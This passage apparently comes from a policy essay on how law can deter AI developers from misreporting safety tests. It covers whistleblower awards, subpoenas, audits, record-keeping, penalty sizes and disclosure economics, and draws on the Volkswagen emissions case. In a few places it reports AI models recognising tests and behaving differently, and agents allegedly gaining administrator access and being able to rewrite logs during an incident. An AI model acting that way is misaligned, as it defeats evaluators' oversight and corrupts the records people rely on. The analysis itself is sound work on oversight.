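MORSECORP also improved its security after the subpoena, perhaps because its contracts required security controls regardless of the score it reported. An AI developer that corrects a false test report often has no similar duty to fix the model.

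A second case involved Illumina, which sold gene-sequencing machines to federal agencies. Erica Lenore, a former director at the company, sued in September 2023. According to Mondaq's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight DOJ’s Enforcement Priorities*, she alleged that Illumina had dismissed her for raising concerns about cybersecurity. The US Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* reports that the government accused Illumina of falsely stating that its software met international and federal security standards. Illumina settled in 2025 for $9.8 million, and Lenore received $1.9 million.

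Employees exposed MORSECORP and Illumina without an accident, whereas SolarWinds, Vale and OpenAI all faced lawsuits after something had visibly gone wrong. The exposure came slowly, since the government alleged that Illumina's conduct had begun in 2016. Skadden's *DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk* (2025) quotes the government's position that Illumina's claims for payment were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". No court ruled on that position.

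The False Claims Act could apply to an AI developer that gave a federal agency a false test report to win a contract. But the report would have to be material to the government's decision to pay, a standard the Supreme Court called "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). If the agency kept paying after it learned the truth, the developer could argue that the report was not material. The act would not cover a false report given only to private customers and the public.

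### SEC awards and protection under SB 53

The SEC also pays whistleblowers. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person who voluntarily provides original information can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, only if the sanctions exceed $1 million. The SEC's sanctions against Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto were each below that threshold, so an employee who exposed one of these companies would have earned no award from that case alone.

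Small penalties can therefore also reduce the chance that a false report is discovered. If the SEC collected the $5 billion penalty from the earlier example, a whistleblower would be entitled to at least $500 million. A researcher with $10 million of the developer's stock might risk its value for that. The $1.9 million that Lenore received would not cover the $2 million the researcher would lose if the news cut the share price by 20%.

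Recent awards have been less encouraging. The SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, down from $255 million the year before (Outten & Golden, 2026). It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* (Whistleblower Network News). *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) found that by August total payments were slightly higher than a year earlier, but the average award was at a record low. These figures show that the reward is uncertain, but not that a good tip is worth less than before, because one very large case can change the totals.

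California's SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, but it protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law, so an employee can report one without believing that the model is dangerous.

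A developer may not punish these employees for reporting or use a contract to silence them. If it does, they can sue. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates on any investigation.

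The law does not protect employees who go to a journalist or an outside evaluator. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One was the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, during reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

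The dismissals may have had nothing to do with a false report. But an employee who wanted to correct one would be much safer writing to the attorney general than to METR, even though METR might understand the problem sooner.

### Forcing a developer to hand over documents

State attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, as the FTC can. On August 3, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all records of how it kept its evaluations safe, including any complaints or recommendations about safeguards during testing. They warned that a court could penalize OpenAI for losing evidence, and told it to protect employees who lawfully reported wrongdoing.

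The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) then ordered OpenAI to describe every safety measure it used in the tests that led to the attack, and to produce drafts as well as final documents. If a relevant document no longer exists, OpenAI must explain who destroyed it, when, how and why. Officials could use these answers to compare a published claim with what employees wrote beforehand.

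Alabama also demanded the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. These people could tell investigators which claims to doubt. However, OpenAI would have to list its internal critics, which might make other employees more cautious about raising concerns.

The subpoena also refers to an OpenAI blog post as it stood on August 6. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* says lawyers do this when they expect a page to change. If a developer rewrote a safety claim and no copy of the original remained, officials might struggle to prove what the developer originally claimed.

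California's attorney general served his own subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued seven weeks later, and the California Department of Justice accused OpenAI of having "thwarted" the investigation by withholding details of incidents the company already knew about. OpenAI says it engaged constructively.

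Companies often negotiate over what a subpoena covers and send documents in batches, so seven weeks is not long to wait for a full set of test logs. But OpenAI had already told the state how many losses of control it had counted, and a company that can count its incidents can probably describe them fairly soon, unless it is still investigating them. California's complaint is therefore stronger about the delay in describing those incidents than about the slow delivery of documents in general.

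The lawsuit gives California another way to get the records. During discovery, the stage before a trial when each side can demand evidence from the other, the state can question employees under oath and ask a judge to penalize OpenAI if it refuses to cooperate. Discovery could take many months, and a developer might release several models in the meantime.

Officials can demand documents before any accident occurs. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court wrote that a federal agency can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law, and California courts have taken a similar view of state investigations. Choosing what to ask for is harder. A long system card may contain hundreds of claims about tests, and without a tip, an attorney general's office has little reason to suspect one more than another.

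Companies can also use attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with their lawyers, to withhold some evidence. After the MORSECORP settlement, the law firm Crowell & Moring suggested that contractors consider commissioning outside assessments under this privilege. An AI developer could try the same with an evaluator's report. The privilege would not normally cover the underlying test logs, so they could still serve as evidence if the developer had kept them.

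### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States as a clean alternative to gasoline. In official laboratory tests, the cars met the American limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, wanted to know how much diesel cars emitted on ordinary roads. It expected the American models to do well because American limits were stricter than European ones.

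The council hired engineers at West Virginia University. In 2013 they fitted portable measuring equipment to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Yet both Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator gave them the official test in its laboratory.

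The university published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, then recalled cars to update their software. California tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Federal and state regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the difference.

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software could recognize an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

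The university's study cost less than $100,000. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to U.S. settlements worth up to $14.7 billion, most of it for buying back cars and compensating owners. The next year it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. Its costs from the case eventually exceeded €30 billion worldwide.

The excess pollution was harmful, but nobody had to trace an illness to a Volkswagen to expose the lie. The engineers could drive the same cars that customers bought and compare the results with a fixed legal limit. But their measurements did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, and the company offered innocent explanations for more than a year. It confessed only when regulators were blocking the sale of its new cars. American officials generally have no similar power to withhold approval of a new AI model.

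### Why an AI test is harder to repeat

Unlike a car buyer, a customer who pays for an AI model usually cannot keep it unchanged, because the customer uses it over the internet and the developer can change the model or its safeguards at any time. Some of the most important tests also use versions that nobody can buy, such as the variant of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals. An outsider who tested the public version might find it harmless and learn little about whether Anthropic had correctly reported its test of that variant.

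Even with the right version of the model, an outsider may lack the developer's test questions, its tools or enough computing power. Developers have good reasons to keep questions about biological weapons secret. They may also block the account of anyone who appears to be building a weapon, even someone who is only testing the safeguards.

The same test can produce different results because models partly choose their words at random. Suppose a developer tries 200 attacks on its safeguards and reports that it blocked 99%. An outsider tries 200 and finds that the safeguards blocked 96%. Two attacks got through in the first test and eight in the second. Even if the tests were identical, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. If each side had tried 2,000 attacks and found the same percentages, chance would be very unlikely to produce the gap, but the outsider might still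 have used better attacks.

Some AI models can recognize a test, as Volkswagen's software did, so an outsider who copies the developer's method may get the same misleading result. Testing under different conditions, as the West Virginia engineers did outside the laboratory, could reveal the problem, but it would not show whether the developer had misdescribed its own test.

The European Commission has more access than most outsiders. Under the AI Act, if a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. To carry out the evaluation, it can request access to the model, including its source code. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

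### What an auditor can find

An auditor can discover that a developer never ran a test without having to run that test. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Duball reports that OpenAI and other companies have made nonbinding commitments to independent auditing in their agreement with the White House.

Audits are more likely to catch a developer who makes many false claims than one who makes a single false claim. Suppose a system card contains 200 factual claims about tests, and an auditor checks 30 at random. If one claim is false, the auditor has a 15% chance of checking it. If ten are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 81%. The auditor could do better by concentrating on the claims that would most affect a release, but a dishonest developer would also take the most care to support those claims.

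Some claims, such as "robust monitoring," take more work to verify. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. An auditor would therefore have to find out what the monitoring system missed, as well as confirm that it was switched on.

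An audit also does little for enforcement if only the developer sees the result. MORSECORP's consultant gave it an accurate score, and the company did not disclose it for almost a year. A law could require auditors to report serious discrepancies directly to the state. It could also limit the developer's influence over the report, since the FTC accused Evolv of helping to shape a supposedly independent one.

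### The records a law would have to require

Most of these methods depend on records that the developer creates and controls. A company generally has to preserve evidence for a lawsuit only once it can reasonably expect one. Before then, a developer can routinely delete old test logs. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only information that a developer redacts from published documents.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to keep records of their tests and results, detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. The version that replaced it follows California's law and appears to have dropped this requirement.

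Aviation already has stricter rules. Kierans and colleagues point to DO-178C, an aircraft software standard that requires documentation throughout development so that authorities can audit it. A similar law for AI safety evaluations would have to require records that could expose the ways a developer might misreport a test.

| Record | False claim it could expose |
|---|---|
| A digital fingerprint of every model version tested or released | A laboratory tested the released model, when it tested an earlier one |
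| A list of planned tests and every run, including failed and abandoned runs | One good result is typical, when the other runs went badly |
| The questions, answers, tools and scoring method for each run | The developer ran 500 trials, when it ran 50 |
| Monitoring logs, including interruptions and who caused them | The developer monitored all testing |
| Contracts, messages and draft reports exchanged with evaluators | An evaluator was independent, when the developer edited its findings |
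| Dated copies of public claims, with the evidence held at the time | The developer had already run a test, when it ran it later |

The fingerprint would be a short code computed from the model's files, and it would change if anyone altered them. The developer could give this code to an outside body without revealing the model. The developer would also have to keep the tested version, so that officials could repeat a disputed test years later.

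A developer would have to register its list of tests before it had any results. Otherwise it could run a test five times, keep the best result and leave no trace of the others. Many clinical trials in the United States must be registered in a similar way, which makes it harder for a drug company to hide the ones that fail.

Someone outside the testing team would need to hold a copy of the logs, or at least their cryptographic hashes, to guard against tampering by the models as well as by employees. A log is poor evidence of what an agent did if the agent could have rewritten it, and California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical company systems.

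Keeping all of this is risky, because a thief could learn a great deal from detailed records of weapons tests. Officials could inspect the most sensitive files on the developer's premises and keep only the fingerprints. They would also need staff who could understand the files. The attorneys general's letter quotes a press report that OpenAI's evaluations generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

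A developer might decide that paying a fine for missing records would be cheaper than producing damaging ones. To prevent this, a law could presume that a claim about a test was unsupported if the developer could not produce the required evidence. SEC examiners already make a similar presumption about investment advisers' advertisements.

Suppose that, with good records, a false report has a 10% chance of being exposed by an employee, 15% by an auditor and 5% by an outside test. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 27%. If the state then wins three-quarters of its cases, the overall chance of a penalty, q, is about 20%, which is enough for a $5 billion penalty to deter a lie worth $1 billion. If the developer can legally delete the logs, all of these chances fall together, because the employee has less proof to offer and the auditor has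 less to check.

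## Whether the penalties are large enough

A penalty deters a misstatement only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment is at least as large as the developer's gain. If the chance of punishment is 20%, the penalty must be at least five times the gain. Whether the law allows a penalty that large depends on the maximum for one violation and on how many violations a court finds.

### The maximum under each law

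Federal agencies normally raise their maximum penalties for inflation every year. The White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase, so the SEC (2026) announced in July that it would keep using the 2025 amounts. The table gives the maximums as of late 2026 and the largest gain that one maximum penalty would offset if q were 20%.

| Law | Maximum penalty for a company | Gain that one penalty offsets if q is 20% |
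|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $200,000, then $600,000 |
| UCL (California) | $2,500 per violation | $500 |
| Texas and Florida consumer protection laws | $10,000 per violation | $2,000 |
| FTC Act, for breaking a final administrative order | $53,088 per violation | About $10,600 |
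| Securities Act, in the SEC's own proceedings | $108,246 per violation, $541,227 for fraud, and about $1 million for fraud with large losses or gains | About $200,000 at most |
| AI Act (EU), for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 0.6% of annual revenue |

The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Business and Professions Code, 2025), or SB 53, sets the same $1 million maximum penalty whether a developer makes a false statement, fails to provide a required document, fails to report an incident or violates its own safety framework. *Violations* (New York General Business Law, 2026) covers the same four failures.

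The FTC's figure comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). According to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*, each breach of an order counts as one violation, but if a company keeps failing to obey an order, each day counts as a violation. A company that failed to obey for a year would then owe at most $19.4 million.

The SEC can ask for more in federal court, where it must now bring contested fraud cases if it wants a penalty. A judge can set the penalty at the company's entire gain from the violation and also make the company give up its profits from it. The total is then roughly twice the gain, which deters a lie if q, the chance that the company has to pay, is at least 50%.

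### How courts count violations

Small penalties per violation can add up to a large total, as they did in California's largest known penalty for misleading safety information. Ethicon, part of Johnson & Johnson, sold mesh that surgeons implanted in women to treat incontinence and weakened pelvic muscles. The state sued in 2016, alleging that Ethicon's instructions and marketing left out or played down serious risks, including chronic pain. After a nine-week trial, a judge found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the state's False Advertising Law. At $1,250 per violation, the penalties came to nearly $344 million.

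The California Court of Appeal reduced this to $302 million in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022). It struck out the penalties for sales conversations, sponsored lunches and health fairs because the state had no evidence of what Ethicon's representatives had said there. It upheld the rest. The trial judge had counted each misleading instruction packet, brochure or advertisement as a violation, and the state did not have to prove that a particular patient had read a particular brochure. An item that broke both laws counted twice, so it could have cost up to $5,000.

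An AI developer is more likely to publish a safety claim on one web page than in 100,000 brochures. If a court counted each communication as a violation, a false claim on that page might be a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $2,500. If it counted each reader, and a million Californians had read the page, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

California courts have used both methods. In *Olson* (1979), a real estate agent had placed a misleading newspaper advertisement eight times. An appeals court refused to count every copy, because the circulation of the *Los Angeles Times* alone could have produced a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each law, which would have violated due process. It counted at least one violation for each publication, plus one for every person who read the advertisement or responded to it. Later courts allowed the state to count every letter a lawyer had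 mailed to homeowners, and to use Nielsen ratings to estimate the audience for a tax preparer's television commercials.

The Johnson & Johnson court accepted the count of communications partly because Ethicon had aimed them at well-defined groups of doctors and patients. A developer's emails to business customers would be similarly targeted. A public safety page is closer to a newspaper advertisement, so the state would have to show how many people read it or bought a subscription because of it. The developer's server logs could supply much of that evidence.

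In a brief supporting Johnson & Johnson, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that courts should count violations by the number of consumers a company advertised to, not the number of communications it sent. That rule would help a company that sends the same doctor ten brochures, but a developer's single web page could count as a million violations if a million people read it.

The total penalty depends on the amount per violation as well as the number of violations. Judges set that amount based on factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct, whether it was deliberate and how much the company is worth. Ethicon argued for less than $1,250 per violation because its communications had not themselves hurt anyone. The appeals court dismissed this as "mere semantics" and allowed the trial judge to consider what had happened to patients. Harm can therefore affect the size of an act-based penalty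 even though the state does not have to prove it, so a developer whose model had injured nobody would have a better argument than Ethicon for a low figure.

### What a month's head start is worth

Suppose a false safety report lets a developer release a model one month early, and the extra month is worth $500 million. If q, the chance of punishment, is 20%, the penalty must be $2.5 billion to offset that gain. A single $1 million penalty under SB 53 has an expected cost of $200,000. Even if punishment were certain, the developer would keep $499 million of its gain.

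Under the UCL, a penalty of $2,500 for each of a million users would total $2.5 billion, just enough to make the lie unprofitable. But at the $1,250 per violation that Ethicon paid, the total would be $1.25 billion, and the developer would still expect to profit by $250 million.

Anthropic's accounts allow a less arbitrary estimate of the gain. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September 30, which is about $5.7 billion a month, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

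An earlier release would not usually be worth a whole month's revenue, because running the models costs money and customers would keep paying for the old model in the meantime. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15%, excluding stock-based pay and certain charitable charges. Applying that margin to one month's revenue gives $850 million. This is probably too high if most customers would wait for the new model, and too low if many would move to a competitor and stay there. Still, based on this estimate, $500 million seems a reasonable order of magnitude for a company of this size.

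If the gain is $850 million and q is 20%, the penalty must be $4.25 billion to deter the lie. At the maximum rate, that would take 1.7 million violations under the UCL or 4,250 under SB 53. Even 4,250 is many more than the number of claims about safety tests in any system card. The original version of SB 53, with its $10 million maximum, would have required 425 violations, so it too would have been too weak to deter this lie through fines alone.

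The maximum European fine rises with a company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and the third quarter brought the total to $33.3 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion. At a q of 20%, this would offset $300 million of the gain. But the Commission calculates the limit from the previous year's revenue, which favors companies that are growing quickly. A fine imposed in 2026 would be based on 2025, when Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was only $2.6 billion.

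### A legal cap in place of bankruptcy

Anthropic could afford the $4.25 billion penalty, which is about 3% of the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If the penalty were limited only by Anthropic's ability to pay, a 0.6% chance of punishment would be enough to deter a lie worth $850 million.

Under SB 53 the limit is instead the $1 million cap. A developer with $146.6 billion can lose no more to that fine for one false statement than a start-up whose entire assets are worth $1 million. A legislature can fix this by amending the statute, which it can't do when a firm is judgment-proof because it has too little money.

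A law could tie the maximum penalty to something that grows with the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the vetoed SB 1047 had penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. That is a hundred times the cap in SB 53, but at a q of 20% it would offset a gain of only $20 million. A cap based on the developer's gain would work better, although the state would then have to prove how much the developer gained by lying.

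Ability to pay could still matter if a lie affects the value of the whole company. According to media reports in October, Anthropic wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in its public offering. A false report that raised such a valuation by 1% would be worth $15 billion to $20 billion to shareholders. At a q of 20%, the penalty would have to be $75 billion to $100 billion, or half to two-thirds of the money Anthropic had available.

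### Delays, bans and prison

A court order that keeps a model off the market can deter a rich company without a large fine. If a lie brings a release forward by one month and q is 20%, a five-month sales ban offsets the expected gain, whether a month is worth $500 million or $5 billion. Developers regard delay as costly. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that Anthropic put off training its next base model for more than a month while it improved security. Anthropic warned investors that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead.

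A judge may be unwilling to order such a ban. An injunction is meant to prevent further violations, so a judge might tell the developer to correct the report and then allow sales to continue. A ban would also hurt customers who had built their businesses around the model.

Texas wants OpenAI to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). Such a review would slow every release and make another false report easier to catch. However, as with California's nuisance claim, the judge would first have to decide what counts as safe.

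The penalty clauses in two frontier AI laws, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, provide only for fines. New York's original RAISE Act also let the attorney general seek court orders, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

A long-term order, such as the 20-year one against IntelliVision, lets a court fine the company if it makes another false claim. At $53,088 per violation, a $4.25 billion penalty would require about 80,000 violations. A court could reach that number by counting every customer who received the false claim, but it might then reduce the amount for each. In a 1981 case against *Reader's Digest*, a federal appeals court counted almost 18 million mailings as separate breaches of an FTC order, yet the magazine's publisher paid only $1.75 million, about ten cents per mailing.

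The SEC can also ask a court to ban an individual from serving as an officer or director of a public company. A ban could matter a great deal to founders like Anthropic's, because seven of them control the company through special shares. It would matter less to the head of a private company with no plans to go public.

Personal fines deter executives only if they pay the fines themselves. Companies often cover their executives' legal costs and buy insurance for them, so the company may end up bearing the fine. SEC settlements commonly forbid such reimbursement for penalties. A judgment against Sam Altman in the Texas case would deter less if OpenAI could pay it for him.

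Nobody can reimburse an executive for time in prison. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, which claimed that its machines could run many blood tests from a few drops of blood. She admitted at her trial that she had added drug companies' logos to reports Theranos showed to potential partners and investors, making it look as though those companies had endorsed its technology. An AI developer could misuse an evaluator's name in the same way. Holmes settled with the SEC in 2018 for a $500,000 penalty and a ten-year ban from running public companies. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. Theranos had closed by then, so fining the company would have been useless.

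The same jury acquitted Holmes of defrauding patients. Prosecutors must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, which is even harder than proving scienter in a civil case. Criminal charges are therefore best suited to forged or invented tests, and are unlikely to deter a developer from choosing a weak test and describing it too favorably.

### The case against very large penalties

The Constitution forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveler failed to report that he was taking $357,144 in cash out of the country, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that taking the full amount would be grossly disproportionate to the offense. The money was lawful, and his failure to report it deprived the government only of information. A developer that misreported a test of a harmless model could make a similar argument.

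The Johnson & Johnson court took a broader view of harm. It reasoned that Ethicon had harmed every patient, including those whose implants worked, because they had made an important medical decision without accurate information. In assessing the penalty, the court considered the company's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties under similar laws, and the company's ability to pay. The penalty was less than 0.5% of Johnson & Johnson's $70.4 billion net worth.

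The comparison with similar laws could help a developer argue for a smaller penalty. Johnson & Johnson pointed to a federal law that capped penalties for medical device violations at $1 million. The court agreed that the cap, if relevant, favored the company, but found that the other factors outweighed it. An AI developer facing a $2.5 billion UCL penalty could cite SB 53, in which California's own legislature set a $1 million maximum for false statements about catastrophic risk. That cap could therefore reduce what a court awards under the UCL, the one California law that might otherwise produce a large enough penalty.

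Johnson & Johnson (2022) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that businesses need fair notice of such severe penalties and that uncertainty may discourage lawful speech. The Court declined to hear it. The argument about notice has some force for AI developers, since no court has decided how to count violations on a web page, but less for a company that invented a test result, because the company needed no warning that this was wrong.

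Large penalties are harder to defend when the error was honest. Suppose a developer publishes a system card with 200 claims, and each has a 0.1% chance of leading to a penalty because of an innocent mistake. The chance of at least one penalty is about 18%. If each penalty were $2.5 billion, publishing the card would cost the developer an average of $500 million, and leaving out half the claims would save it $250 million. The UCL does not require proof of intent, so a developer could be penalized for an innocent mistake, although a judge would presumably impose a far smaller penalty for one. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith largely removes the problem, but only for cases under SB 53.

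The people who pay a corporate fine may also be innocent. An executive might mislead the public, sell shares at a high price and leave, while a pension fund that bought those shares loses money when the state fines the company. In a 2006 policy statement, the SEC said it would consider whether a penalty would further harm shareholders whom the company had already deceived. But shareholders as a group benefit from a profitable lie that nobody discovers, and they elect the directors who hire the executives, so fining the company gives them a reason to want honest executives.

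### Evidence on deterrence

Ethicon's conduct suggests that the threat of a fine may not be enough. Ethicon knew by October 2012 that California was investigating, and the appeals court observed that the company could have changed its communications then to limit its liability. Its instructions stayed largely the same until about 2015, when it expanded the list of possible complications after a request from a Canadian regulator. Even the revised instructions left out some risks.

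Orders have a mixed record too. The FTC accused both Google and Facebook of breaking earlier privacy orders. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was about one month's revenue, and its share price rose when the news broke, presumably because investors had feared something worse. However, these cases show only the failures, since a company that obeyed its order or decided not to lie would not appear in a list of enforcement cases.

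Broader studies are more useful but are not conclusive. In a 2014 review of research on corporate crime, the criminologist Sally Simpson and colleagues found little consistent evidence that legal punishment alone deters companies. Combinations of measures, including inspections, seemed to work better. None of the research concerned AI developers, but the finding fits the condition qF ≥ g, because a fine has little effect if nobody is checking.

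Being caught can cost a company much more than the fine. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied American companies that the SEC had accused of misstating their finances. In a 2008 paper, they estimated that the damage to a company's reputation was 7.5 times its legal penalties on average. In another paper that year, they found that 93% of the managers whom the government held responsible had lost their jobs by the end of the case. If a false safety report had similar consequences, a $500 million fine could cost a developer over $4 billion in total, close to the amount needed to deter a lie worth $850 million to the developer.

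Whether the penalties are large enough depends on whether customers and investors feel cheated. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that companies accused of breaking environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which suggests little damage to their reputations. Pollution mostly hurts people who do not buy from the polluter. A false report about a chatbot's safety for children might drive away parents, but a business that uses a model to write software might keep using it even if the developer misreported a biological weapons test.

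## How developers can avoid liability without becoming safer

A penalty large enough to make lying unprofitable still leaves a developer with other ways to deal with a bad test result. The developer can keep quiet, describe its tests too vaguely for anyone to prove the description false, run fewer tests so that it has less to misreport, or admit the danger and release the model anyway. All four can be legal, and none makes the model safer. Whether they benefit the developer depends largely on how customers and officials react.

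### Why silence should give a developer away

A developer that publishes nothing about a test has usually not told investors a half-truth about it. But Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose a seller of boxed apples may withhold the number in each box but may not lie about it. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. By the same reasoning, they should expect a box with no label to be empty.

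Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar conclusion about a salesman who can hide data but cannot misreport it. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume anything he hides is very unfavorable, so he does best by disclosing everything, a result economists call unraveling.

Suppose five AI developers score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a safety test, where a higher score is safer. Each point adds $1 million to what a developer's customers will pay. Customers know that all five ran the test, but they don't know the scores. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average score of 30 and pay each developer $30 million. The developer with 50 can earn $50 million by publishing, so it does. The other four now average 25, so the developer with 40 publishes too. The average of the remaining three is 20, and the developer with 30 publishes. The average then falls to 15,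 and the developer with 20 publishes. Customers can then infer that the last developer scored 10.

Customers' suspicion of developers who withhold test scores can push them to disclose only if a developer with a score of 10 cannot get away with claiming 50. Dye (2017) notes in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* that the result depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. If those laws were enough by themselves, officials could punish lies and rely on customers' suspicion to make developers disclose.

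Real customers often don't assume the worst when a seller withholds information. Before 1994, American makers of salad dressing could generally choose whether to print nutrition facts on the bottle. The economist Alan Mathios found that low-fat dressings carried the labels and most of the fattier ones did not. When the labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share, evidently because some shoppers had not assumed that unlabeled dressings were high in fat.

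### When silence pays

Customers cannot conclude much from a developer's silence if they don't know whether a test took place. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold news that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

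The example changes if it includes five more developers that have never run the safety test. On average they are as safe as the first five, so customers would pay each of them $30 million if they knew which developers were untested. The developers with 30, 40 and 50 still publish. That leaves seven silent developers with an average of 25.7, and customers pay each of them $25.7 million. The developers with 20 and 10 stay silent because publishing would lose them $5.7 million and $15.7 million. The untested developers lose $4.3 million each because customers suspect them of hiding bad results.

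Publishing can also be expensive, because detailed results might help competitors or help criminals find a model's weaknesses. Suppose all five original developers have run the test, everyone knows it, and publishing costs $12 million. The developers with $50 million and $40 million still publish. The one with $30 million would have $18 million left if it published and $20 million if it stayed quiet with the two below it, so all three stay quiet and the unraveling stops.

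A developer may not know which test result its audience would prefer. A high score on a hacking test, for instance, might attract a cybersecurity company but alarm a bank. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses how this uncertainty can keep a firm quiet.

The biggest difficulty for catastrophic risk is that the people in danger may not be the customers. Developers in the example publish because each point is worth $1 million to them. If customers care about reliability and price but not biological weapons, a better score on a biological weapons test earns a developer nothing, so developers have no commercial reason to publish one. Unraveling is therefore more plausible for a chatbot's safety for children, which matters to parents choosing between products, than for its potential to help start a pandemic.

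### Saying less after enforcement

A developer that doesn't want to stay silent can make vague claims. Grossman distinguishes claims that a buyer can check, such as a diamond's weight, from claims such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can check because "best" has no precise meaning. A developer's promise of "industry-leading safety" is similarly vague. A perfectly rational customer would give it no more weight than silence, but a real customer may find it reassuring.

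Environmental advertising offers some evidence about whether enforcement makes companies say less. Greenhushing means playing down or hiding real environmental work, and Callaway Climate Insights describes a study which found that up to a quarter of firms do it. The University of Bath's *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins* (2025) reports interviews with marketers in accommodation, food and wellness businesses. Managers said they feared being accused of greenwashing, or exaggerating their environmental record, even though some had done real environmental work.

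Canada tightened its law on environmental claims in 2024. Lisa DeMarco, a climate lawyer quoted in National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*, said some companies' "kneejerk reaction" was not to disclose. Companies were unsure what the law meant by "adequate and proper testing", a phrase that would be at least as hard to apply to AI. Jennifer Quaid, another expert in the article, thought companies were overstating the danger, because the regulator had the resources to pursue only the worst cases.

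International comparisons offer similar evidence. In a 12-country survey of companies reported by TriplePundit, France, which has laws against greenwashing, had the largest share of quiet companies, at 82%, and the United States, which has fewer such rules, had the second smallest. But countries differ in many other ways. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (2025) attributes companies' reticence to political attacks as well as courtroom defeats, and found that most were continuing their environmental work.

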